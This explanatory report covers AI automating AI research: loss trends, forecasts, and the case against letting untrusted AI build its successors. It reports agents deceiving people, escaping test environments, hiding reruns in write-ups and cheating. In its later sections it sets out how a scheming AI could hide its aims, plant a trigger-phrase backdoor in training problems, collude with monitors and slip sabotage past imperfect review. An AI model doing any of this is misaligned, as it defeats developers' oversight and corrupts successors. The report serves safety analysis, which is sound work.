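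Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains why he cares about this number in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Predicting text is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, because a program that predicts which tokens are likely can give them shorter codes. Pachocki thinks the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a good compressor, and other methods mostly harness it.

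His post includes OpenAI's own record of loss on code from the company's codebase that the models had not seen in training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Steps this small can matter because a great deal of ability can depend on the last few tokens that a model finds hard to predict.

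In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record, which covers 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as companies use more compute, would suggest a slowdown instead, because each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller improvement than the last.

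### What else could explain the faster fall

The sevenfold figure depends as much on slow progress in earlier years as on fast progress in 2026. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026. But it fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, which took only months. By this measure, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved for most of the next three years. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, notes how small the gap is between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

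In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that this pattern has a simple explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem. On this account, it could then apply two years of ordinary human research all at once and use much more compute than its previous models had needed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks that anyone who proposes another should first rule it out.

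This is a strong objection to treating the bend in the curve as evidence of AI R&D automation, because a company that is catching up can improve very quickly without any help from AI. If OpenAI was using up a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog is gone, whereas loss should keep falling quickly if AI-driven research is the main cause. OpenAI has had too few models since February to tell which explanation is right.

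The measurements might also be misleading. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer makes longer tokens, each is harder to predict, and loss per token can rise even when the model has improved. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the curve could understate progress in the flat years. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, which *Don't Worry About the Vase* considers possible but doubtful. OpenAI admits that the set of test code is small. Because the test consists of code, a shift towards more code in the training data could also lower the loss without an equal improvement in predicting other text.

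Even a correct measurement of loss leaves out a large part of AI progress. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models were therefore improving considerably during the flat years in ways that the loss record does not capture.

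The reverse problem has appeared in 2026, with loss falling much faster but no matching break in the trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that predicts text better may gain less from reasoning at length, so its test scores need not improve as quickly as its predictions. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that had less review than its usual reports.

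### What the companies choose to publish

The companies that produced these records decide what to measure and when to release the results. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, so figures about how much their own engineers use such agents are also good advertising. Neither company would have to publish a measure that showed no increase. Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up is more convincing for this reason, although a company could also play down its progress to avoid regulation.

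Some of the disclosures are unflattering or could help competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Pachocki wrote that publishing the loss record gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He published it to support a proposal for shared safety limits, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's loss curve. Publishing such records over many years would make it harder for a company to show only the favorable ones.

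Giving outsiders access helps, but METR's work at Anthropic shows the limits of that access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question of how much AI contributed. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

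The same access revealed a disagreement that the public figures could not have shown. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. But METR, unlike Anthropic, thought it plausible from much the same data that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations continuing access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

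More access would not provide a comparison group. Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done in 2026 without Claude, and the companies also acquired more chips as they adopted AI. A company could compare teams allowed different amounts of AI use, but METR's second trial with programmers showed how strongly people resist working without it. A more practical experiment would limit the number of agents per team instead of banning them, and count how many of each team's ideas went into the next model.

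## What AI researchers and forecasters expect

AI companies keep much of the best evidence on AI R&D automation private, so outsiders also rely on the judgement of people who work at these companies or follow the field closely. Nearly all of these people expect AI to do more AI research, but they disagree about whether progress will then accelerate sharply or level off. In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their forecasts earlier, largely because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

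### The workshop behind *When AI Builds AI*

The July 2025 workshop brought together people from frontier companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half. Toner and colleagues report broad agreement that an intelligence explosion is possible and that preparations should begin now. Participants differed widely on how likely it is.

Those with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. They often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation would work. Toner and colleagues describe four:

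- In an explosion, AI does a growing share of the research, and the gain in productivity rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold, then 100-fold and more. Progress becomes so fast that remaining bottlenecks soon disappear.
- In a fizzle, AI also does a growing share, but the extra research brings too little improvement to keep the process going.
- Under Amdahl's law, AI takes over some activities, such as coding, but never learns to do others, such as devising new research programmes. Those activities limit the overall pace.
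- In an expanding pie, researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will resolve the disagreement, because each group can explain away evidence against its view. In 2025, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that would soon improve. When AI takes over more tasks, people who expect fast progress see the start of an acceleration. Those who expect slow progress reply that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so success on them is weak evidence of how AI will do on the rest. Clear evidence about the hardest tasks, such as setting research priorities, may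 appear only shortly before full automation.

Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside AI companies. Some thought it obvious that an AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others thought it would need a lot of new data for each field and have to learn by trial and error in the real world. If the second group is right, large effects elsewhere would lag behind full automation inside the companies, which would give governments some time to respond.

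### Interviews with researchers

Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) was an early attempt to find out why researchers disagreed, through detailed interviews with eight of them. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the other five came from other businesses and nonprofits.

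Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth for technical reasons, such as a lack of compute. At least 11 of those 16 were also among the 20 who named the risk. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 had much the same weakness.

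Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. This may be because company staff know more. They see results before publication, and one said that they had watched past arguments against rapid progress turn out to be wrong. But companies also need investors, which gives their staff an incentive to predict rapid progress, and people who already believe in it are more likely to join. Academics have the opposite incentive. One PhD student said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

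It is hard to allow for a company's financial stake in its own forecasts. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which plans to sell shares to the public, wrote in its filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The statement could attract buyers for the shares, but companies can face lawsuits over misleading statements in such filings, so Anthropic also had a reason to be careful.

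The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found through papers on self-improvement, related workshops and personal recommendations, and only 14% took part. This made the sample much more likely to include people who take the subject seriously. The finding that 80% of interviewees consider automated AI research one of the gravest risks therefore can't be generalized to all AI researchers.

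The split between companies and universities may also have narrowed since 2025. Chan and colleagues, who include prominent academics as well as company staff, wrote in 2026 that AI was on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years, and possibly all of it. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Again, they chose to sign a paper on the subject, so their views may not be typical of the field.

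### A survey with probabilities

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey that asked for probabilities instead of general views. It had only 18 participants: eight experts in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on subjects other than AI.

The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 through 2023. METR measured progress by how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match the newer models. The experts' median estimate of the probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

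Participants then made forecasts on the assumption that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%, so such a result would remove most of the disagreement about acceleration. No comparable evidence exists yet, because the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues ran lasted only six days each and both failed.

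The groups disagreed far more about what acceleration would do to the world. They considered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy use within a year. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress had tripled in speed.

### The shift in November 2026

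The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians were somewhat later because they put more than half the probability on all the later years together.

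The group has since moved its dates several times. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates slightly earlier and added a new method. They had previously relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete to count as an automated coder. The new method extrapolates how much AI speeds up engineers. If AI makes them 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. Doubling that gain three times raises it to 1, 2 and then 4, which makes engineers 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast as without AI.

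A much larger change came on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029, and the other forecasters expected it later. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

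Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the main reason. From the report's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, about 80% of it due to AI, they calculated that AI alone had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of a gain that large by November at less than 4%.

The group then estimated the new date in several ways:

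| Assumption | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgement keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation keeps changing as it has | late 2027 |
| Each further point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds more research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
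| The group's own model is right, in the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Several of these calculations start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's figures, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The February date is the most doubtful because the group kept its old model and selected the few simulated runs in which AI had already sped up progress as much as METR estimated. If the model was wrong because it left something out, those runs may predict future progress poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

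Their earlier forecast also gave them a reason to doubt the new evidence. They say METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the speed-up was 1.3 times and AI was still responsible for 80% of the increase, AI would have made progress only about 1.2 times as fast. A forecaster who had thought 1.7 very unlikely should therefore give more weight to the low end of METR's range.

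### Many forecasts from one estimate

Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* on 19 November that the forecasting group Sentinel had also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028. Two groups chose earlier dates within weeks of each other, but their forecasts are not fully independent evidence, because forecasters read the same reports and one another's work.

For example, the day after METR's report appeared, Cotra used it to argue that a simple extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but not on that project. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her essay before publication, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt helped with the modelling. Greenblatt also helped write up the 2025 workshop, as did Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*. If METR's estimate is too high, many of the November forecasts will be wrong for the same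 reason.

Some readers drew more limited conclusions from the METR report. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He thinks the report rules out the view that a shortage of compute prevents any large gain from AI labour, because such a gain has already happened. A shortage could still limit progress later.

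Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If so, less new information arrived in November than the sudden change in forecasts suggests.

### The case for later dates

Tadepalli (2026, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with them. One of his objections is that they concern only AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often think that AI will lack data and experience in other fields, as some participants at the 2025 workshop did. Evidence about research at Anthropic doesn't bear on whether they are right.

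He also thinks that experimental compute explains more of the acceleration than METR allowed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth of experimental compute makes progress 1.24 times as fast. This is a good objection, but experimental compute would explain only part of the change. If the causes multiply, dividing 1.9 by 1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.5 for AI and everything else.

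Tadepalli's argument about staff estimates is more damaging. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. If the gain were even sevenfold, he calculates, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models, and he doubts that its researchers believe this. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff rather than go back from the latest AI to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates from this that AI made them only about 1.3 times as fast. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, and the answer leaves out what researchers had gained from it, so the total gain must be larger.

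Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which recently caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks even though people had assumed its internal models were weaker. This would be surprising if having the best AI for doing research were already decisive, but Google may have had more chips or better ideas.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes in their daily work. At an 80% success rate, a projection based on METR's benchmark has AI completing tasks 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A fixed gap would only delay automation. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take less than two years if the length of tasks AI can complete in real work grew as fast as METR's time horizon has since 2023. But Naam finds that the gap grew between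 June and October, and if that continues, forecasts based on benchmarks will predict automation much too early.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve over the past 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with results and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' 8% in METR's survey, though the period that question covers hasn't ended.

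Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such a solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

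Forecasts more closely related to AI research also underestimated progress, but by less. Most forecasters on a panel that Todd joined in 2025 expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd himself forecast about six hours by the end of the year, which looked on track in October. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that events had moved at 70–90% of the speed predicted in its own forecast, *AI 2027*, which would make it one of the most accurate.

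These results cover too short a period to show that the fastest forecasts will keep doing best. They also mostly concern tasks whose answers a computer or an expert can check, while the November forecasts depend on AI learning to choose good research directions. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

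## The argument that an untrustworthy AI researcher is dangerous

If the November forecasts are even roughly right, AI companies will soon have to decide whether to let their systems design the next ones. The argument against doing this with an AI they can't trust, as Bengio and colleagues make it, has three premises:

- The AI has aims that its developers did not intend.
- It does part of the work of building its successor.
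- People cannot check all of that work.

If all three premises are true, the AI could build something into its successor to serve its own aims. The argument doesn't include an estimate of how likely this is, and some premises have much better support than others.

### Aims of its own

Bengio and colleagues think that ordinary training can produce unintended aims in two ways. Developers first train a language model to imitate human writing, including the writing of people who lie, compete and want to stay alive. They then reward the model for good answers and completed tasks, and it may learn a different goal from the intended one, as the coin-collecting agent did. Avoiding shutdown helps an agent with almost any goal, because it can't finish its task if someone switches it off. Money and influence are also useful for almost any goal.

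An agent with such aims would also have a reason to hide them. Developers who discovered them would probably retrain the agent or shut it down, so a sufficiently intelligent agent could better achieve its aims by behaving well until nobody could stop it. Trying to remove deception might make this worse, because training away every deception developers detect may leave a model whose deceptions they can't detect. Bengio and colleagues point out that a test can reveal deception but can't certify that a model is free of it.

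This is the most disputed premise. AI agents have deceived people and broken out of test environments, but a model can do both without having any lasting aim. To tamper with a successor, an agent would have to act consistently across thousands of separate sessions, because the successor may not be finished for months. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to know how likely this is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which people should proceed with great care when a possible harm is extreme and its probability is unknown.

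### Work on the successor

AI almost certainly does part of the work of building its successors. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's production code. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, gives more recent figures for OpenAI. Each researcher there now directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year, and agents complete nearly half of their multi-hour research tasks without human help. AISI notes that the more of this work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next.

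Some AI research tasks give an AI much more influence over its successor than others. An agent that writes practice problems or grades answers has a large effect on how the next model behaves, because training reinforces whatever gets high grades, while an agent that makes a database faster has almost none. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 practice problems, puts a rare phrase in 50 of them and marks a harmful answer as correct whenever the phrase appears. The successor might then behave normally until somebody typed the phrase. Testers could not find the phrase by trying every possible one, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 phrases of ten words.

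A misaligned AI researcher would find it harder to pass on all its aims to a successor than to build in a back door that gives it some control over the newer model. A back door doesn't require knowing how to give a model a chosen set of aims reliably. Nobody knows how to do that, and the AI might not know either, so its successor could end up pursuing different aims from its own.

### Bengio's plea

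Bengio repeated the warning in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview recorded in April 2026 and published by 80000_Hours (2026). His main request to AI companies was "don't use an untrusted AI system to design the next generation". He said models can often tell when someone is testing them, so one that seems honest may be pretending. He wants companies to set a very high bar for letting an AI design its successor. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought it more likely that companies would have the AI monitor itself and feel reassured when it reported no problems.

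An untrusted AI may be perfectly honest, but nobody has established that it is. Bengio's request therefore puts the burden of proof on the companies, and it makes sense even if most models have no hidden aims. Good test results alone can't meet that burden, because an honest model and one that pretends to be honest can produce the same results.

### Four routes to harm

Of the four main routes to harm, only deliberate tampering needs a scheming AI, one that hides its aims while pursuing them. Chan and colleagues describe this as a misaligned AI "poisoning" the development of its successors. The AI could add a back door, distort the training data or weaken the tests that would reveal a problem.

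A model can also pass on bad traits unintentionally. Companies use existing models to write training examples for new ones and to grade their answers. If the grader gives higher scores to confident answers, the new model learns to sound confident, and it may later grade its own successor. Suppose a model overstates its results in 5% of its reports, and each new generation does so a tenth more often than the last. After eight generations the share is almost 11%, though no single generation raised it by more than one percentage point. Testers who compared each model only with the one before could easily miss the trend.

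AI researchers could also produce safety results that are wrong but convincing. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, models repeated training runs, kept the best ones and largely left this out of their write-ups. InnovationEval tested capabilities research, where a false result mostly wastes time and chips. The same habit would be more dangerous in safety research, because a false result might lead a company to give a model more freedom. Suppose a safety test catches an unsafe model 90% of the time. An agent with no hidden aim, trying only to get a good result, could run the test ten times with slightly different settings and report only a pass. If the runs are independent, it would have a 65% chance of getting at least one.

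Even a completely honest AI could speed up progress so much that testing and regulation fell behind. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure what models can do, assess the risks and develop protections. If a thorough safety assessment takes three months and a company finishes a new model every six weeks, two newer models will exist by the time the results arrive. Field and colleagues reported 25 interviews, and 20 of those interviewed considered the automation of AI research a serious risk. The Attack Surface, a newsletter by one of the researchers behind the interviews, attributes their concern to the possibility that testing and regulation would fall behind.

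Faster progress would weaken some defences more than others. Chan and colleagues note that in computer security, AI can speed up both the threats and the fixes. In biology, it could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Chan and colleagues also expect people to lose some of their ability to oversee AI research as they do less of it, because they will have fewer chances to notice problems and less expertise to fix them.

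Evidence that AI systems don't scheme would therefore address only part of the danger. Making AI researchers honest would prevent deliberate tampering and many of the misleading safety results, but it would not slow progress down. The goal-free AI that Bengio and colleagues propose as a remedy would likewise mainly address the problem of trust.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

The usual reply to Bengio and colleagues is that people don't have to trust an AI researcher if they can check its work, and that checking work is easier than producing it. This is often true. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 and 97 are correct takes one multiplication. When an agent claims to have made a program faster, an engineer can run the old and new versions and compare their running times and outputs.

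Checking works best in mathematics. Mathematicians can write a proof as code for a program such as Lean, which checks that every step follows from earlier ones. A proof that passes is correct even if an untrustworthy AI wrote it. A person still has to read the statement of the theorem, because the AI could prove something slightly different from what was asked, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

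In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, a large test of how much work this kind of checking can cover. The manuscripts reported solutions or progress on 372 problems, roughly 9% of the approximately 4,000 the company had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check.

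That leaves almost 400 papers that people have to check by reading. If each took an expert 20 hours, checking them all would take about four years of full-time work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the publication "the beginning, not the completion".

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts because of errors. Three out of 722 is a low rate, but it counts only the errors found in the first day. The quick withdrawal shows that public checking can work, but also that wrong results got past whatever checks OpenAI had made before publication, even in a field where a proof is either valid or not. There is no sign that the model was trying to hide the errors. An AI trying to get a false result accepted would put the mistake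 where readers were least likely to look.

Much of AI research is harder to check than mathematics. Tests can show whether a program does what its users asked, but not that it does nothing else. Tests of a trained model have the same limit, and nobody can simply read the model's parameters to find out what else it does.

This problem is most serious in safety research. Suppose an AI proposes a training method meant to remove hidden aims, and models trained with it stop deceiving their testers. The method may have removed the aims or taught the models to hide them better. The test scores are the same in both cases, and researchers have no agreed test to tell them which has happened. The AI Security Institute (2026) discussed the use of AI to build AI in a letter of 29 November to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. The institute considers that current safety methods have "significant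 limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Some safety research is easier to check. Anthropic's agents worked on a problem whose correct answers the researchers already knew, so they could measure exactly how well each method did. They also caught some agents cheating, though they may have missed other cases. The reply to Bengio and colleagues is therefore strong for some safety problems but weak for others, including the question of whether a model is trustworthy.

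### Too much work to check

Even where checking work is easier than producing it, there may be too much to check. If an OpenAI researcher directs six agent-days of work per day, and reviewing the work properly takes a fifth as long as doing it, each day's work takes 1.2 days to review. The researcher falls further behind every day, even if they do nothing else. ai-monitor reports that around 30,000 agents run at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, far more than its staff could follow.

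Companies can reduce the load by having people check only the riskiest changes and using AI to monitor the rest. This works well for ordinary mistakes. It is less reassuring against a scheming AI, because a monitor built on the same model might share its aims as well as its blind spots. Bengio and colleagues think that copies of one AI, or an AI and its improved successor, might cooperate against people simply because they had the same goals. A company can use a different model as the monitor, but a weaker model chosen because the company trusts it more will also understand less of what it reads.

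### What happens after the first catch

An imperfect check can still give good protection, depending on what a company does when it finds something. Suppose an AI tries to slip harmful changes into its successor's training code, and review misses 1% of them. If the AI makes 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99^200 = 87%

That is less hopeless than it sounds, because review would catch about 198 of the 200 attempts. The chance that it would catch none is 1 in 10^400, so the AI could hardly expect to go unnoticed.

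If the company fixes each bad change it catches and keeps using the model, the 87% figure still holds. If it stops using the model after the first catch, a bad change gets through only if the first attempt succeeds, and the chance of that is 1%.

Real companies would fall between these two cases, because a harmful change can look like an ordinary bug. Suppose reviewers recognise only one in ten of the harmful changes they catch as deliberate, and treat the rest as honest mistakes. There is then about a 9% chance that a harmful change gets through before they stop the model. If they recognise only one in a hundred, the chance is about 50%. A company can therefore become much safer by investigating suspicious bugs instead of just fixing them.

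Catching one copy in sabotage is also evidence about all the others, because they share the same parameters. If a human researcher sabotages a project, the company dismisses that person and has no special reason to suspect the rest of the staff. With an AI, the company would have to suspect every copy and recheck everything the model had contributed. It might lose most of its research workforce in a day, which gives managers a strong reason to decide that a suspicious change was probably an accident.

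The assumption that attempts are independent is also generous. A 1% miss rate could mean that reviewers have a 1% chance of missing any bad change, or that they always miss one kind in a hundred. An AI that knew which kind would need only one attempt. The 1% may also be too low, since Anthropic's automatic check would have missed most of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site, although those bugs had already got past earlier checks.

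### The case for automating safety research

Refusing to use AI researchers also has risks. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up safety research as well as capabilities research. Anthropic's agents have already outperformed two of its researchers on one safety problem. A company with hundreds of thousands of AI researchers could assign many of them to problems that a few hundred people work on today. Today's models are also probably easier to check than future ones will be, which is a reason to use them for as much safety research as possible before stronger models arrive.

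This argument works only if safety research speeds up enough. If AI makes all capabilities research ten times as fast, but can be trusted with only the half of safety research that people can check, safety research as a whole becomes 1.8 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. A company could make up some of the difference by moving its human researchers to the half that AI can't be trusted with, or by slowing its work on capabilities until safety research caught up. Extra AI labour makes such a slowdown more useful, but a company might still not choose one.

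Refusing to use AI researchers could also give less careful developers the lead, because rivals that keep using them will probably build the most powerful systems first. Bengio accepts that this pressure exists. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compared it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which companies and countries cut corners on safety because it is rational for each of them, though bad for everyone. He concludes that they need international agreements, while many people at the companies conclude that the careful developers should stay ahead.

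The argument about rivals shows that a company that refuses alone puts itself at a disadvantage, but not that using an untrusted AI is safe. A company that builds a compromised successor gains nothing from building it first. Every company can also tell itself that it is the careful one. The argument is more convincing for a company with a clear lead, which can use part of that lead for checking, than for companies that are nearly level.

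Delay could also harm the public, since Chan and colleagues expect faster AI progress to bring medical cures and other benefits years or decades earlier. They also warn that a government with a badly designed power to slow AI research could use it to hold back every company except one it favours. Bengio and colleagues do not rule out ever building a superintelligent agent, since people might need a safe one to defend themselves against a dangerous one. They object to relying on an untrusted agent to find out how to make a superintelligent one safe.

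Both sides therefore have reason to use AI for work that a computer or a person can check properly. They disagree mainly about work that nobody can check well, such as deciding whether a training method makes a model honest, and about work like grading, where small errors spread to every later model. Bengio's demand that an AI be shown to be trustworthy before it is used is much harder to answer there.

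### Precautions already promised

According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the safety policies of the leading companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all listed autonomous AI improvement among the risks they intended to reduce. Such policies usually promise stronger protections once a model's ability to do AI research reaches a set threshold.

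In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement if it helped as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" threshold was full automation of AI research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At "High", the framework called for security controls, which mainly protect a model from theft. At "Critical", OpenAI promised to halt development until it had worked out adequate protections. ai-monitor reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has classified as "High" in this category.

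A threshold works only if the measurements are reliable, and the company usually does the measuring. If crossing a threshold would lose it time or money, the company has a reason to find that it hasn't crossed it. Evaluators can also disagree about much the same data, as METR and Anthropic did about Anthropic's July models. It is also unclear where routine development ends and something more dangerous begins. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson examines which forms of AI-driven development call for stronger safeguards.

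Disclosure laws could let outsiders check some of this. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. But Chan and colleagues find that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice either cover the internal use of AI for research poorly or don't specify which figures companies must report.

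Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring reports on how much research AI does, how companies oversee it and what goes wrong. They also suggest that independent evaluators test models before companies use them internally, since a model can influence its successor long before it reaches customers. Auditors could work inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. Some automated research could run on networks with no connection to the outside world. That would make it harder for an AI to escape, but it wouldn't stop the AI from tampering with the model it was building.

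In Britain the measures are still voluntary. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s primer of 30 November sets out actions that developers could take and evidence that would help governments and the public track AI R&D automation. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) observed that risks now appear earlier, during development. The institute said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers, but hoped that the practices it worked out with them could later inform formal standards.

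In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list gaps that voluntary practices leave open: independent verification of safety claims, controls on internal use, mandatory incident reporting and a power to make companies stop. A government would need that power if a company caught its AI researcher tampering with a successor and decided to carry on.

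## Experiments and incidents that test whether AI researchers can be trusted

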